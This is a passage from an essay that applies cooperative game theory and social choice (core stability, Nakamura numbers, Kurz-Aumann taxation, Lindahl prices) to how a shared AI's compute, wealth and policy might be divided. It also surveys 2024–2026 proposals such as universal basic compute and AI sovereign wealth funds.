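| Majority, with a veto for Kofi | Kofi gets everything | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The argument extends to any number of people. If someone receives part of the unit and a winning coalition can do without that person, the coalition can take that part and share it. Stable divisions therefore give everything to the people who belong to every winning coalition, and if no one does, no division is stable. This would be true even if a decision needed the agreement of all eight billion people except any one person. On the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the Council had a prize to divide, the stable divisions would give all of it to those five, in any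 proportions.

A high quota can give a member a veto even if the rules don't explicitly grant one. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions, and the United States has about 16%, so it can block them. If votes over a shared AI were allocated by ownership of compute, the same quota would give Google a veto. If they were allocated by population, India and China could each block a decision by voting as a bloc.

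### How many options a vote can settle

A unit can be divided in infinitely many ways, but voters can reach a stable outcome more easily when they choose from a short list. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 exactly how short the list must be to guarantee one. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member who belongs to all of them. If somebody has a veto, no such coalitions exist, and the number counts as infinite.

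An option is in the core when no winning coalition unanimously prefers another option. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, state Nakamura's theorem that the core is guaranteed to contain at least one option, as long as no one's preferences run in a circle, if and only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number.

With three voters and majority rule, any two winning pairs share a member, but no voter belongs to all three pairs, so the Nakamura number is 3. This means that with two options there is always one that no majority can overturn, but with three there may not be. Suppose Kofi ranks three AI policies X, Y, Z, Lena ranks them Y, Z, X, and Mei ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so a majority can overturn any of the three policies.

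When $n$ people vote and a proposal needs $q$ votes, with $n/2 < q < n$, each winning coalition leaves out at most $n-q$ people. Winning coalitions have no member in common only if every voter is left out of at least one of them, which takes at least $n/(n-q)$ coalitions. The Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no common member, is therefore this ratio rounded up.

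| Voters and quota | Nakamura number | Most options that always include a stable one |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people, simple majority | 3 | 2 |
| Eight billion people, three quarters | 4 | 3 |
| Eight billion people, nine tenths | 10 | 9 |
| 193 UN member states, simple majority | 3 | 2 |
| 193 UN member states, two thirds | 4 | 3 |

Voting by state and voting by head give similar numbers, because the quota matters far more than the number of voters, but they give power to very different people. A majority of states could represent less than a twentieth of humanity, and just over half of all people live in the seven most populous countries.

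The theorem concerns the worst case. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, a large electorate has a stable option about 91% of the time. Raising the quota to cover the remaining cases allows deadlock, in which neither a coalition nor the people outside it can win. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) shows that a rule without a veto can have a Nakamura number above 3 only if it allows deadlock. With a quota of three quarters, a vote of 60% to 40% leaves the existing arrangement in place, which benefits those who do well under it.

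### Policies with more than one dimension

Many choices about an AI are matters of degree, such as how cautious it should be. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if people disagree only about one such choice, and like a policy less the further it is from their favourite, then the median voter's favourite is stable under majority rule. But if they also disagree about a second choice, such as how much computing time should go to poor countries, there is rarely a stable policy.

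Charles Plott's *A Notion of Equilibrium and Its Possibility Under Majority Rule* (1967) works out the conditions for a policy to be stable under majority rule. Suppose the number of voters is odd, their preferences are smooth, and no two share a favourite policy. A policy away from the edge of what is possible can be stable only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. With three voters who judge policies by distance from their favourite, one favourite must lie on the straight line between the other two. A slight change in one voter's opinion can break this pattern.

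In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976), Richard McKelvey showed that if no policy is stable, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. He assumed at least three voters, at least two policy dimensions, and voters who judge each policy by its distance from their favourite.

Three votes are enough to do something similar with the unit of computing time, if the voters may also waste some of it:

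| Step | Kofi | Lena | Mei | Who gains from the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| First vote | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Lena and Mei |
| Second vote | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Kofi and Mei |
| Third vote | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Kofi and Lena |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three people end up with less than a third of their original share. Real voters would probably notice that they were heading for this outcome, and McKelvey's theorem shows only that such a sequence of votes exists. Legislatures are usually more stable than the theorem might suggest, partly because their rules limit who can propose what. But those rules then give much of the power to the people who can make proposals. A company that let the public vote on its AI's behaviour but chose the proposals itself might get almost any result it wanted.

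### Why more voters don't help

In the exchange economy with 100 pairs, every stable division was within about 0.002 of the market one. Majority rule produces no such convergence. If $n$ people hold one unit each, a bare majority can take everything, which gives its members almost two units each, whether $n$ is 101 or eight billion. That division isn't stable, because the losers can offer some of the winners more to change sides.

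Members of a trading coalition receive only what other members give up. A winning coalition also receives what outsiders lose, so it isn't limited by the prices that limit a trading coalition. Adding one member hardly changes what a large trading coalition can do, but the voter who brings a group from exactly half to just over half raises $v(S)$ from 0 to 1, however large the electorate.

### Taxes by vote when owners can destroy

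Most real societies combine votes with property. In *Power and Taxes* (1977), Kurz and Aumann study a democracy in which people start with incomes and set taxes by majority vote. Each citizen keeps a basic right to destroy what they have, for example by going on strike, which prevents arbitrary expropriation. If a majority threatens to take everything the minority owns, the minority can threaten to destroy it first. Nobody carries out these threats, but they determine the compromise. Kurz and Aumann calculate that compromise with an extension of the Shapley value to people who can't transfer utility directly.

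The two-type economy shows how this works. There are as many As as Bs, everybody has one vote, and trade alone gives an A 7 units of each good and a B 3. Imagine again that people arrive in random order. Until half have arrived, they are a minority and can secure nothing. At the halfway point they become a majority and can suddenly use everything they brought. All votes counted equally towards this, so it is worth the same to everyone, half of the average of 5. In the second half, each newcomer adds what their own holdings are worth, 7 or 3. The values are therefore

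$$\text{A: } \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 7 = 6, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 4$$

The vote moves the outcome halfway to equality, like a 50% tax on differences in wealth. Osborne (1984) reports in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?* that 50% is the lowest marginal rate Kurz and Aumann's assumptions allow. The rate is higher if each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of wealth, the rate is two thirds.

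Osborne adds a good that owners can't destroy, such as land, which a majority can take over and farm. Under simple majority rule, the marginal tax rate on land is 100%, so a person's wealth after tax doesn't depend on how much land they started with. The marginal rate on labour is lower because workers can withhold it.

AI chips could belong in either category. If a majority could seize the AI service in the two-type economy, the As would lose their advantage and everybody would get 5, since As and Bs have one vote each and the same 5 units of everything else. Osborne also finds that a higher quota leads to lower taxes, at least for a class of utility functions.

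| What people can do | Each A gets, of each good | Each B gets, of each good |
|---|---|---|
| Leave with their endowment, no vote on taxes | 7 | 3 |
| Tax by a three-quarters majority, owners can destroy everything | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Tax by a simple majority, owners can destroy everything | 6 | 4 |
| Tax by a simple majority, owners can't destroy AI service | 5 | 5 |

The ability to destroy AI service is worth one unit of each good to an A. Chip owners would therefore have a reason to install switches that could disable their hardware remotely, and other voters would have a reason to ban those switches. People could pay the tax in AI service or in money. *Power and Taxes in a multi-commodity economy* shows that the two forms of tax are equivalent when there is a continuum of people, but not when the number of people is finite.

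Osborne also allows for political influence to be unequal, as it usually is. People with more voting weight pay less tax. If influence grows faster than wealth, for example because rich groups lobby more effectively, the poor can pay taxes while the rich receive subsidies.

People with no vote do worse. *Power and Public Goods* (Aumann, Kurz and Neyman, 1987) describes a society in which citizens and noncitizens start with one unit each and only citizens vote on redistribution. Noncitizens can still destroy their goods, but citizens end up with three times as much. By the same reasoning as for the As and Bs, this ratio holds when the two groups are equally large, with each citizen getting 1.5 units and each noncitizen 0.5. If only 4% of people could vote, roughly the American share of the world's population, each voter would get 13 units and everyone else would still get 0.5.

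### When voting rights make no difference

The vote matters much less when everyone gets the same result. In *Voting for Public Goods* (1983), Aumann, Kurz and Neyman studied public goods that are made from privately owned resources and that nobody can be excluded from using. They found that society produces the same goods whether or not minorities may produce any themselves. Their 1987 paper proves that the choice of such goods doesn't depend on how many votes each person has.

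In the paper's example, equal numbers of television fans and book lovers have equal resources and opposite tastes, but only the television fans can vote. The model still predicts an even split between television and libraries. The book lovers gain more from an even split than the television fans lose, so they can afford to buy votes. They need only slightly more than half of the television fans, who compete to be among those paid. With 100 million television fans, each seller loses only about one hundred-millionth of their television by selling their vote, so the price of a vote falls almost to zero.

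A vote on redistribution is expensive to buy, because someone on the losing side may lose everything they own. A vote on a public good is also expensive to buy if the majority can exclude the minority from it. So if a majority could cut its opponents off from a shared AI, votes over the AI would again be expensive to buy.

The economist William Gorman asked why a redistribution plan, which also applies to everyone, isn't a public good on which votes have no effect. Aumann and colleagues reply that their result holds only when the range of possible outcomes is small compared with the number of people. A general rule about what an AI refuses to do might meet this condition, but a policy that could favour or penalise each person separately wouldn't.

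I would not take much comfort from the result, as it shows only that voting rights don't matter, and resources still do.

 The book lovers could buy votes because they had something to pay with. People with neither votes nor money couldn't have bid.

### Political equality, consent and their limits

The simplest argument for giving people votes over a shared AI is that votes treat them as equals, however much land, skill or compute they have. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2012) cites Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, when there are two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when an option gains support. A second argument is based on consent. People who must live under an AI's policy have a claim to help choose it, and nobody can opt out of a policy that applies everywhere.

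*Public-Good Provision in Large Economies* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) studies a large population that must decide whether to provide one indivisible public good. A rule that weighs how strongly people feel can be efficient, but groups acting together can block its outcomes. A rule that withstands such groups can depend only on how many people favour each option, so a simple vote is enough. In this setting, stability in a large population leads to voting rather than to market prices.

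Majority voting ignores how much is at stake for each person, so 51% with a mild preference can outvote 49% who would suffer badly. Drexl and Kleiner partly defend it by showing that, in their model, it produces the most total welfare within a class of plausible decision rules. But that result is about averages, and a minority could still lose every vote.

Property owners have a more specific fear, that the majority will take what they have. Constitutions address this fear by putting some holdings beyond the reach of a vote, and Kurz and Aumann's model shows that even a crude right to destroy can protect half of an advantage. But somebody has to decide which holdings deserve protection, so the dispute about endowments becomes a dispute about constitutional rights. The As keep most of their lead if chips are protected, but lose it if the protection covers only people's bodies and homes.

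Critics such as the philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), argue that most voters know too little to hold power over others. One vote among billions almost never changes the result, so people have little reason to study the technical questions an AI policy raises. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic reply. If 10,001 people each have a 51% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The reply fails if voters are right less than half the time, or if they make the same mistakes, which seems likely if most of them ask the same few AI systems for advice.

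Under any scheme, some people can't vote now, such as young children and people who will be born next century. Others can't vote because the scheme's designers leave them out. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans, and no one in other countries, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results.

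Voters might look after outsiders, but not reliably. In *Give Everybody a Voice!*, Engel and Rockenbach (2014) ran an experiment in which a group's contributions to a common project could help or harm passive outsiders. When the group didn't vote, its members contributed about the same whether this helped or harmed the outsiders. Parents can vote on behalf of children, and trustees could do so for future people, though both would have to guess what those people want. For living adults, the obvious remedy is to give a vote to everyone the AI affects. But people disagree about who is affected, and they can't settle that by voting until they know who may vote.

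## Equal per-person claims

One vote each gives people equal power over a common decision. An equal per-person claim gives them equal holdings, which they can use or trade without asking a majority. If $\Omega$ is the total of every good and there are $n$ people, each of them starts with

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Omega}{n}$$

A coalition containing a tenth of humanity could therefore withdraw from a shared AI and take a tenth of everything, whoever its members were. But most proposals equalise only one part of what people own, and the result depends heavily on which part.

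### Four things to divide equally

An equal share of compute gives everybody the same computing time but does not change who owns land, houses and savings, so it can achieve little when those are unequal. It was enough in the two-type economy because an A and a B already had 5 units each of everything else. Suppose instead that both start with 5 units of AI service, but an A has 9 units of everything else and a B has 1. At prices of 1 and 1, their budgets are 14 and 6, so after trading, an A again has 7 units of each good and a B has 3.

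An equal share of income from AI gives people money but leaves control of the systems with their owners. Somebody also has to decide what counts as AI income. A bank that uses AI to cut its costs, for example, doesn't report the saving separately.

An equal share in AI firms entitles people to future profits and perhaps to votes, but a firm that falls behind its rivals may end up worth nothing.

An equal share of all alienable resources covers everything one person can transfer to another, including chips, land, company shares and money. Roemer's test of exploitation uses this rule. Only this version gives everyone the same budget for trading goods, but it leaves out skill.

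| What people share equally | Can they sell it? | Can heirs receive it? | Can people pool it? | Can they lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, each period's share | Only unused credits, if these last | Yes | Yes, an unused hour is gone |
| Income from AI | Future payments only if the law allows it | Savings, but not the claim | Yes, once paid | Payments fall if the income falls |
| Shares in AI firms | Yes, unless a rule forbids it | Yes | Yes, with any votes | Yes, if the firms fail |
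| All alienable resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through bad luck or bad trades |

These are only the most natural answers, and a legislature could change nearly all of them.

### Trade from equal shares

Noor and Tomas each start with 5 units of AI service and 5 of everything else. Noor gets 3 points of satisfaction from a unit of AI service and 1 from a unit of everything else, while Tomas gets 1 and 3. They swap one for one until Noor has 10 units of AI service and Tomas has 10 of everything else. Each now has 30 points, up from 20, and would get only 10 from the other's bundle.

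They don't envy each other because either could have bought what the other has. At market prices $p$, equal endowments have equal values, so for any two people $i$ and $j$

$$p \cdot x_j = p \cdot \omega_j = p \cdot \omega_i$$

Person $i$ could afford $x_j$ but chose $x_i$, so $i$ doesn't prefer $x_j$. This holds for any number of people with any tastes. Economists call such an allocation a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

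The equal-division core is the core when everyone starts with an equal share. A coalition $S$ with $|S|$ members can block a division if it can make all of them better off using

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,\Omega$$

With two people, any stable division is free of envy, whatever prices they agree on. The equal share lies halfway between their two bundles, so if Noor preferred Tomas's bundle to her own, she would also prefer the equal share, which she could have kept by refusing to trade.

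With three people, stability no longer rules out envy. Suppose Ines joins with Noor's tastes and the same starting share, so there are now 15 units of each good. Noor gets 8 units of AI service, Ines gets 7, and Tomas gets all 15 units of everything else. Ines would rather have Noor's bundle, but she can't gain by leaving. Alone she would have 20 points instead of 21, and she and Noor could reach only 40 between them, less than their present 45. Tomas wouldn't leave with either woman, because he has 45 points and would get at most 40 even if he kept everything the two of them started with.

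If the group doubles, so that there are two people in each position, two Ineses and one Tomas together hold 15 units of each good. Each Ines can take 7.4 units of AI service, and Tomas can take the remaining 0.2 along with all 15 units of everything else. All three gain, so the old division is no longer stable. The market division gives Noor and Ines 7.5 units of AI service each, and no coalition can block it, however large the group. By core convergence, the stable divisions of a very large population all lie close to market equilibria, and envy almost disappears.

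Equal endowments also remove the large owners who got in the way of convergence. In Anderson's bound of $2Ls$ on the average gap from the market, the largest holder's fraction $s$ is now one eight-billionth. Even with 1,000 goods, the gap is at most

$$2 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.00000025$$

of average wealth. With Google's quarter of the world's compute, two goods were enough to raise the bound to 1. But the improvement lasts only while people decide separately. A fund that manages everyone's chips is one large principal again.

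### From universal basic compute to a wealth fund

Sam Altman suggested universal basic compute on the All-In podcast in May 2024, saying that "everybody" would get a share. According to TechSpot, he never gave further details. He had earlier run an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

A year later, Altman was more specific about who would get a share. He spoke to the comedian Theo Von on the podcast *This Past Weekend*, in an episode from 23 July 2025 (Metacast, *#599*, 2025). According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he said that monthly cheques wouldn't be good for people and that he would want an ownership share in what AI creates. He suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all eight billion people, with a trillion tokens each, which they could trade, pool for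 projects or sell.

A trillion tokens a year for each person would be about 32,000 tokens a second. At the end of 2025 there was roughly one H100-equivalent for every 400 people, so each H100-equivalent would have had to produce almost 13 million tokens a second. That is far more than such a chip can produce with a large model, so the trillion-token figure is best read as an illustration.

OpenAI's own proposal is narrower. On 6 April 2026 the company released a policy paper that included a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI by investing in AI companies and in firms that adopt the technology, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The Decoder points out that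 the paper is mostly about the United States, though it says solutions "must ultimately be global". OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" on its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

The paper leaves open where the fund's money would come from. Gardels recalls that Altman has separately suggested an annual tax on highly valued companies, paid in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 28.

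Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would create a sovereign wealth fund through a one-time tax of 50% of the equity of AI companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, according to the summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, some of it directly to people and some for purposes such as health care and housing. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

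In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that might make payments to specific groups of people, and Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" in reply, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that stockholders still have to approve the plan and that the company hasn't said who would be eligible.

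Musk promised American children shares in SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI. Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that by late November the pledge had grown to two shares per child, one from the company and one from Musk, together worth about $255. The company's share would go into a Trump Account, a government-sponsored investment account for children with Social Security numbers.

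| Proposal | What each person would get | Who counts | Could they sell their claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2024 | A slice of a model's compute | "Everybody" | Yes |
| Altman, 2025 | A trillion tokens | All eight billion people | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A stake in a fund | Every citizen | Not specified |
| Sanders, 2026 | Possibly over $1,000 a year | Everyone in America | The fund keeps the shares |
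| SpaceX and Musk, 2026 | Two shares | Children in America | Within about five years, under account rules |

### Citizens or everyone

If all of Sanders's 5% dividend went to individuals, they would receive $350 billion a year. That is a little over $1,000 for each person in the United States, or about $44 for each person on Earth.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This premise supports the smaller payment better than the larger one, because a Kenyan whose writing helped train a model belongs to humanity as much as a Texan does. A defender of the bill can reply that Congress can tax American companies and pay American residents, while no comparable body exists for the world. That is a reason to start in one country, but it doesn't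 show that people elsewhere have no claim.

SpaceX has 13.58 billion shares. If all eight billion people owned the company equally, each would have 1.7 shares. Under a pledge that uses about 1% of the shares, each American child can get more than 1.7 only because almost everyone else gets none.

These plans also give individuals little control. Lin calculates that the company's half of the gift leaves Musk with roughly 82% of the votes. Sanders's fund would vote its shares through seven commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

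Critics of the funds worry that they would also tie the public to the AI companies' risks and harms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* is broadly sympathetic to the bill but warns that Americans would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset", since their dividends would depend on companies that displace workers and burn fossil fuels.

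Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska because technology companies differ greatly from the industries behind most sovereign wealth funds. One relevant difference is that Alaska's fund receives royalties from oil on state land, whereas a state that wants half of an AI company must first take it from its owners.

### Equal shares and unequal needs

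A division can be free of envy and still leave some people much worse off. Suppose Noor is blind and uses 3 units of her AI service to have text read aloud and her surroundings described. She may not want Tomas's bundle, which contains no AI service. She lacks his eyesight, but the envy test doesn't count that as part of his bundle.

Dworkin's imaginary insurance could cover disability as well as low earning power. Suppose people with equal budgets of 10 units don't yet know who will need help with a disability, and one in ten will need 3 extra units. A premium of 0.3 each covers the cost and leaves everyone with an equal claim to 9.7 units for other purposes. But somebody has to estimate what people would have paid, and for some conditions no affordable premium would be enough.

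### What happens when people sell

Suppose everyone on Earth receives $44 a year from AI and may sell the right to all future payments. Someone in urgent need, for whom $130 in a year is worth only $100 today, values that right at about $147. An investment fund that accepts a 5% return values it at $880. Both sides gain from a sale at $300, and within a few years the fund could own the claims of most of the world's poor.

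Something like this happened in Russia, where from 1992 the government gave each citizen a voucher for shares in state firms. Many people sold theirs quickly for cash, and managers and investment funds bought them up. (A separate programme in 1995, which transferred large firms to a few bankers, also did much to concentrate ownership.)

A temporary ban on sales only delays the problem, and it annoys people in the meantime. CNBC's *If Elon Musk gifts SpaceX stock through Trump Accounts* (2026) explains that families can't refuse donated stock and generally can't sell it for five years, though for older children the restriction ends sooner, at the close of the calendar year in which they turn 17. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained to CNBC that families can't choose the asset or get out of it, even if the company gets into financial trouble.

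Banning all sales would be worse, because Noor and Tomas would be stuck with 5 units of each good. A better rule lets people sell this year's compute or spend this year's payment, but not sign away later years. Altman's tokens could work like this if they arrived annually. Alaska's fund already works this way, since residents receive a dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, but have no share of the fund to sell. Under this rule, a bad decision costs at most a year's income. But the rule also stops a farmer from selling ten years of payments to raise money for a well. Lenders will try to get around it unless courts refuse to enforce debts secured on future claims.

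### Births, deaths and registers

If newborns receive claims, everyone else's share shrinks. With ten billion people instead of eight, the $44 would fall to $35. If newborns don't receive claims, inheritance soon makes the shares unequal. Two parents who each hold one share leave two shares to an only child, or half a share to each of four children.

Congress faced this problem with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971. The act created corporations to hold land and money, gave most Alaska Natives then alive 100 shares each in a regional corporation, and barred them from selling the shares for twenty years. Congress later extended the bar unless shareholders vote to lift it, which has largely prevented outsiders from buying up the corporations. But children born after the cut-off date in December 1971 received no shares, and could get them only by gift or inheritance until some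 corporations voted to issue new ones.

Recurring claims that end at death avoid this problem, but they make each person's income depend on other people's decisions to have children. One could fix a total for each country, so that population growth reduces only the shares of that country's residents. A child in a fast-growing country would then receive less than a child elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with an equal claim for each person.

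Any such scheme also needs a list of people. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five had no registered birth, and a scheme that relied on official papers would leave them out. Governments paid per person would have an incentive to exaggerate their populations. Eligibility is unclear even for the SpaceX gift. The company promised its share to "currently active" accounts, and IBTimes UK's *Not Every US Child Qualifies for Elon Musk's SpaceX Shares* (2026) notes that SpaceX hasn't explained whether every automatically created account qualifies.

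### Owners who would rather keep what they have

Anyone who now owns more than an equal share will lose under equal claims. As with the transfer of 4 in the two-type economy, a law that imposes equal claims has to limit what owners can take with them when they leave. Sanders's bill tries to do this within one country. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it was still run from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same.

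Gifts avoid the fight because the owners choose the amount. Diamandis, who wants far more people to own shares, calculates in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026) that Musk's original pledge of one share per child and Anthropic's fund together equal about two days of American wages and benefits. Children also have no claim to a second gift if the donor changes his mind. Musk has said he will donate another share every year, but Lin notes that neither Musk nor SpaceX has explained how that would work.

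One compromise is to apply equal claims only to new chips. The latest year's sales make up about 60% of the total, so after another year of similar growth, a public claim to half of the new chips would cover about 30% of the total. Investors would surely build less if they had to give away half of what they built, so the public might have to pay for some of the chips.

### Why equal?

Equality looks like the natural starting point when nobody has a prior claim. Dworkin's shipwreck survivors land on an island that no one owns, and if one of them demanded a double share, the others could reasonably ask why. Nozick objected that most things belong from the start to the people who made or bought them. AI chips are such things, so the island argument applies to them only if there is a reason why their buyers' claims don't count, or count for less.

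Diamandis offers the Homestead Act of 1862 as a precedent for sharing out a valuable asset. The US government offered settlers equal plots of 160 acres, and about 1.6 million claims succeeded. But much of that land had belonged to Native Americans, whom the scheme treated as if they had owned nothing.

The argument from training data doesn't support equal shares either. If people deserve a share because their writing was used to train the models, a prolific author deserves more than someone who has never posted anything. A better argument for equality is that nobody deserves to profit from the luck of owning the right company at the right time. But this applies equally to inherited land and old fortunes, so it supports dividing all alienable resources and gives no special reason to begin with compute.

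People who agree on equal shares must still choose whether to divide by person or by some other unit, such as the state. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations received an equal share and split it evenly among its residents, a resident of Tuvalu would get over 100,000 times as much as a resident of India. The obvious argument for dividing by person is that states matter only because of the people in them. Most readers will find this convincing, but it is a moral argument and does not follow from the definition of the core.

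## When everyone lives under one AI policy

An AI's goals apply to everyone it serves, so they are what economists call a public good, or a public bad if they do harm. A limit on what a shared AI may do can be both, as when it protects people who fear engineered pathogens but also blocks a biologist's research.

Leaving also works differently, because it helps those who want fewer limits more than those who want stronger ones. If a country finds the shared AI too permissive about biology and builds a stricter one, it is still exposed to any pathogens that people design with the permissive one. A country that finds the shared AI too strict can build a laxer one and still benefit from everyone else's restraint.

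### Personal prices for a common policy

Duncan Foley extended the core to public goods in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* (1970). In his version, a coalition can use its members' endowments to make public goods for itself, but it gets nothing from outsiders. As Kroer and Peters (2025) recount in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, Foley also introduced an equilibrium that he named after the economist Erik Lindahl, who had proposed related ideas about personalised taxes in 1919. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person faces their own prices for the public goods, and at those prices everyone wants the same amounts, whereas people in an ordinary market buy different amounts at shared prices.

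Suppose that Ruth and Omar share an AI and must decide how much safety testing to pay for. An amount $G$ of testing is worth $6\sqrt{G}$ to Ruth and $2\sqrt{G}$ to Omar, and each unit costs 2. An extra unit is worth $3/\sqrt{G}$ to Ruth and $1/\sqrt{G}$ to Omar, so they want the same amount if her price is three times his. Their prices must add up to 2, which makes them 1.5 and 0.5:

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{G}} = 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{G}} = 0.5 \quad \text{both give} \quad G = 4$$

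Ruth pays 6 for testing that is worth 12 to her, and Omar pays 2 for testing that is worth 4 to him. Together they cover the cost of 8.

Foley proved that a Lindahl equilibrium exists and lies in the core under mild conditions. Here, Ruth could gain 4.5 by paying for her own testing, and Omar could gain 0.5 by paying for his. The total gain is 8, so Ruth's gain in the core can be anything from 4.5 to 7.5. In the Lindahl equilibrium, she gains 6.

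Wealth doesn't affect the amount of testing in this example, but it often would. Suppose instead that a unit costs 1, Ruth always spends 60% of her wealth on testing and Omar always spends 20% of his. If each has 10, they buy 8 units. If Ruth has 15 and Omar has 5, they buy 10. The change in endowments changes the policy they both live under.

Some people may need a negative price. If testing delays a medicine that Omar needs, he might have to be paid for each unit of testing, while Ruth pays more than the unit costs. Hammond notes that personal prices for the same feature of a common environment can differ in sign, but that harmful effects tend to violate the second welfare theorem's convexity conditions. For example, if Omar can stop using an AI once it becomes bad enough, further deterioration does him no more harm. If he were paid any fixed amount per unit of deterioration, he would then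 want an unlimited amount of it.

### A core that doesn't shrink

In the two-type exchange economy, the core shrank towards a single division as pairs joined. Suppose now that there are $n$ people, half with Ruth's tastes and half with Omar's, and that a unit of testing costs $n$. The cost per head is then always 1, as it was for two people. (With a fixed total cost, testing would become almost free per person in a large population.) A coalition of $a$ Ruths and $b$ Omars can gain at most

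$$v(S) = \max_G \left[(6a+2b)\sqrt{G} - nG\right] = \frac{(3a+b)^2}{n}$$

If all the Ruths leave together, they gain 4.5 each, and if all the Omars do, they gain 0.5 each. When people with the same tastes receive the same gain, no other coalition narrows the range of possible gains. Each Ruth can therefore get anything from 4.5 to 7.5, whether there are two people or eight billion.

The core doesn't shrink, because a small coalition can't reproduce the economy on a smaller scale. In an exchange economy, a tenth of the traders, with a tenth of the goods, can do everything the whole group does. Here, a tenth of the people have a tenth of the money but must still pay the full price of testing. If they leave, they gain an average of 0.4 each, compared with 4 if everyone takes part.

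The core no longer guarantees equal treatment either. A single Ruth can secure only $9/n$ alone, which is almost nothing in a large population, and some divisions in the core give her no more than that while other Ruths do well. In the exchange economy, she could have undercut a better-treated Ruth, but here a coalition gains little from replacing one contributor with another when it could keep both.

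Thomas Muench's *The Core and the Lindahl Equilibrium of an Economy with a Public Good* (1972) shows that the core can contain far more than the Lindahl equilibrium, even when the economy has a continuum of people, as Aumann's exchange economy does. The designers of a shared AI therefore can't defend Lindahl prices as the only stable way to pay for a common policy.

Considering only small coalitions doesn't help. Hammond (1994), in *Four Characterizations of Constrained Pareto Efficiency in Continuum Economies with Widespread Externalities*, studies effects such as greenhouse gases in a continuum of people, where no finite group can change the total. Stability against such groups leads to competitive trade in private goods, but people take the common environment as given, and society still has to decide what that environment should be. A village that dislikes a global AI's goals would be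 in much the same position.

### What the others do after a group leaves

Foley's core assumes that outsiders contribute nothing once a coalition leaves. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, consider this unreasonable because outsiders often have their own reasons to contribute. They compare Foley's assumption with others in a model of pollution control. The same model could also describe states that limit dangerous uses of AI.

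Every region benefits from the total amount of control, and a region that provides $z$ units bears a cost of $z^2/2$. A coalition of $s$ regions does best if each member provides $s$ units. If four regions cooperate, each provides 4 units and gains $16 - 8 = 8$. If only one region leaves, it provides 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, and its gain depends on what the other three do.

| What the other three regions do | Total control | Gain to the region that leaves |
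|---|---|---|
| Provide nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Act separately, providing 1 unit each | 4 | 3.5 |
| Stay together and provide 3 units each | 10 | 9.5 |
| Go on providing 4 units each | 13 | 12.5 |

A region stays if it expects either of the first two responses, because it already gains 8, and leaves if it expects either of the others. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco assumed in 1993 that the remaining coalition would stay together, while Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed in 1997 that the outsiders would act separately.

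Ray and Vohra instead require each coalition to predict correctly which other coalitions will form. If one of four regions leaves, the other three do best by staying together, so the first region leaves and gains 9.5. The others gain 5.5 each, and the total falls from 32 to 26. With five regions, everyone cooperates, because if one left, the other four would split into one and three, and the region that left would gain 10.5 instead of 12.5. Full cooperation is next possible with eight regions and then with 13.

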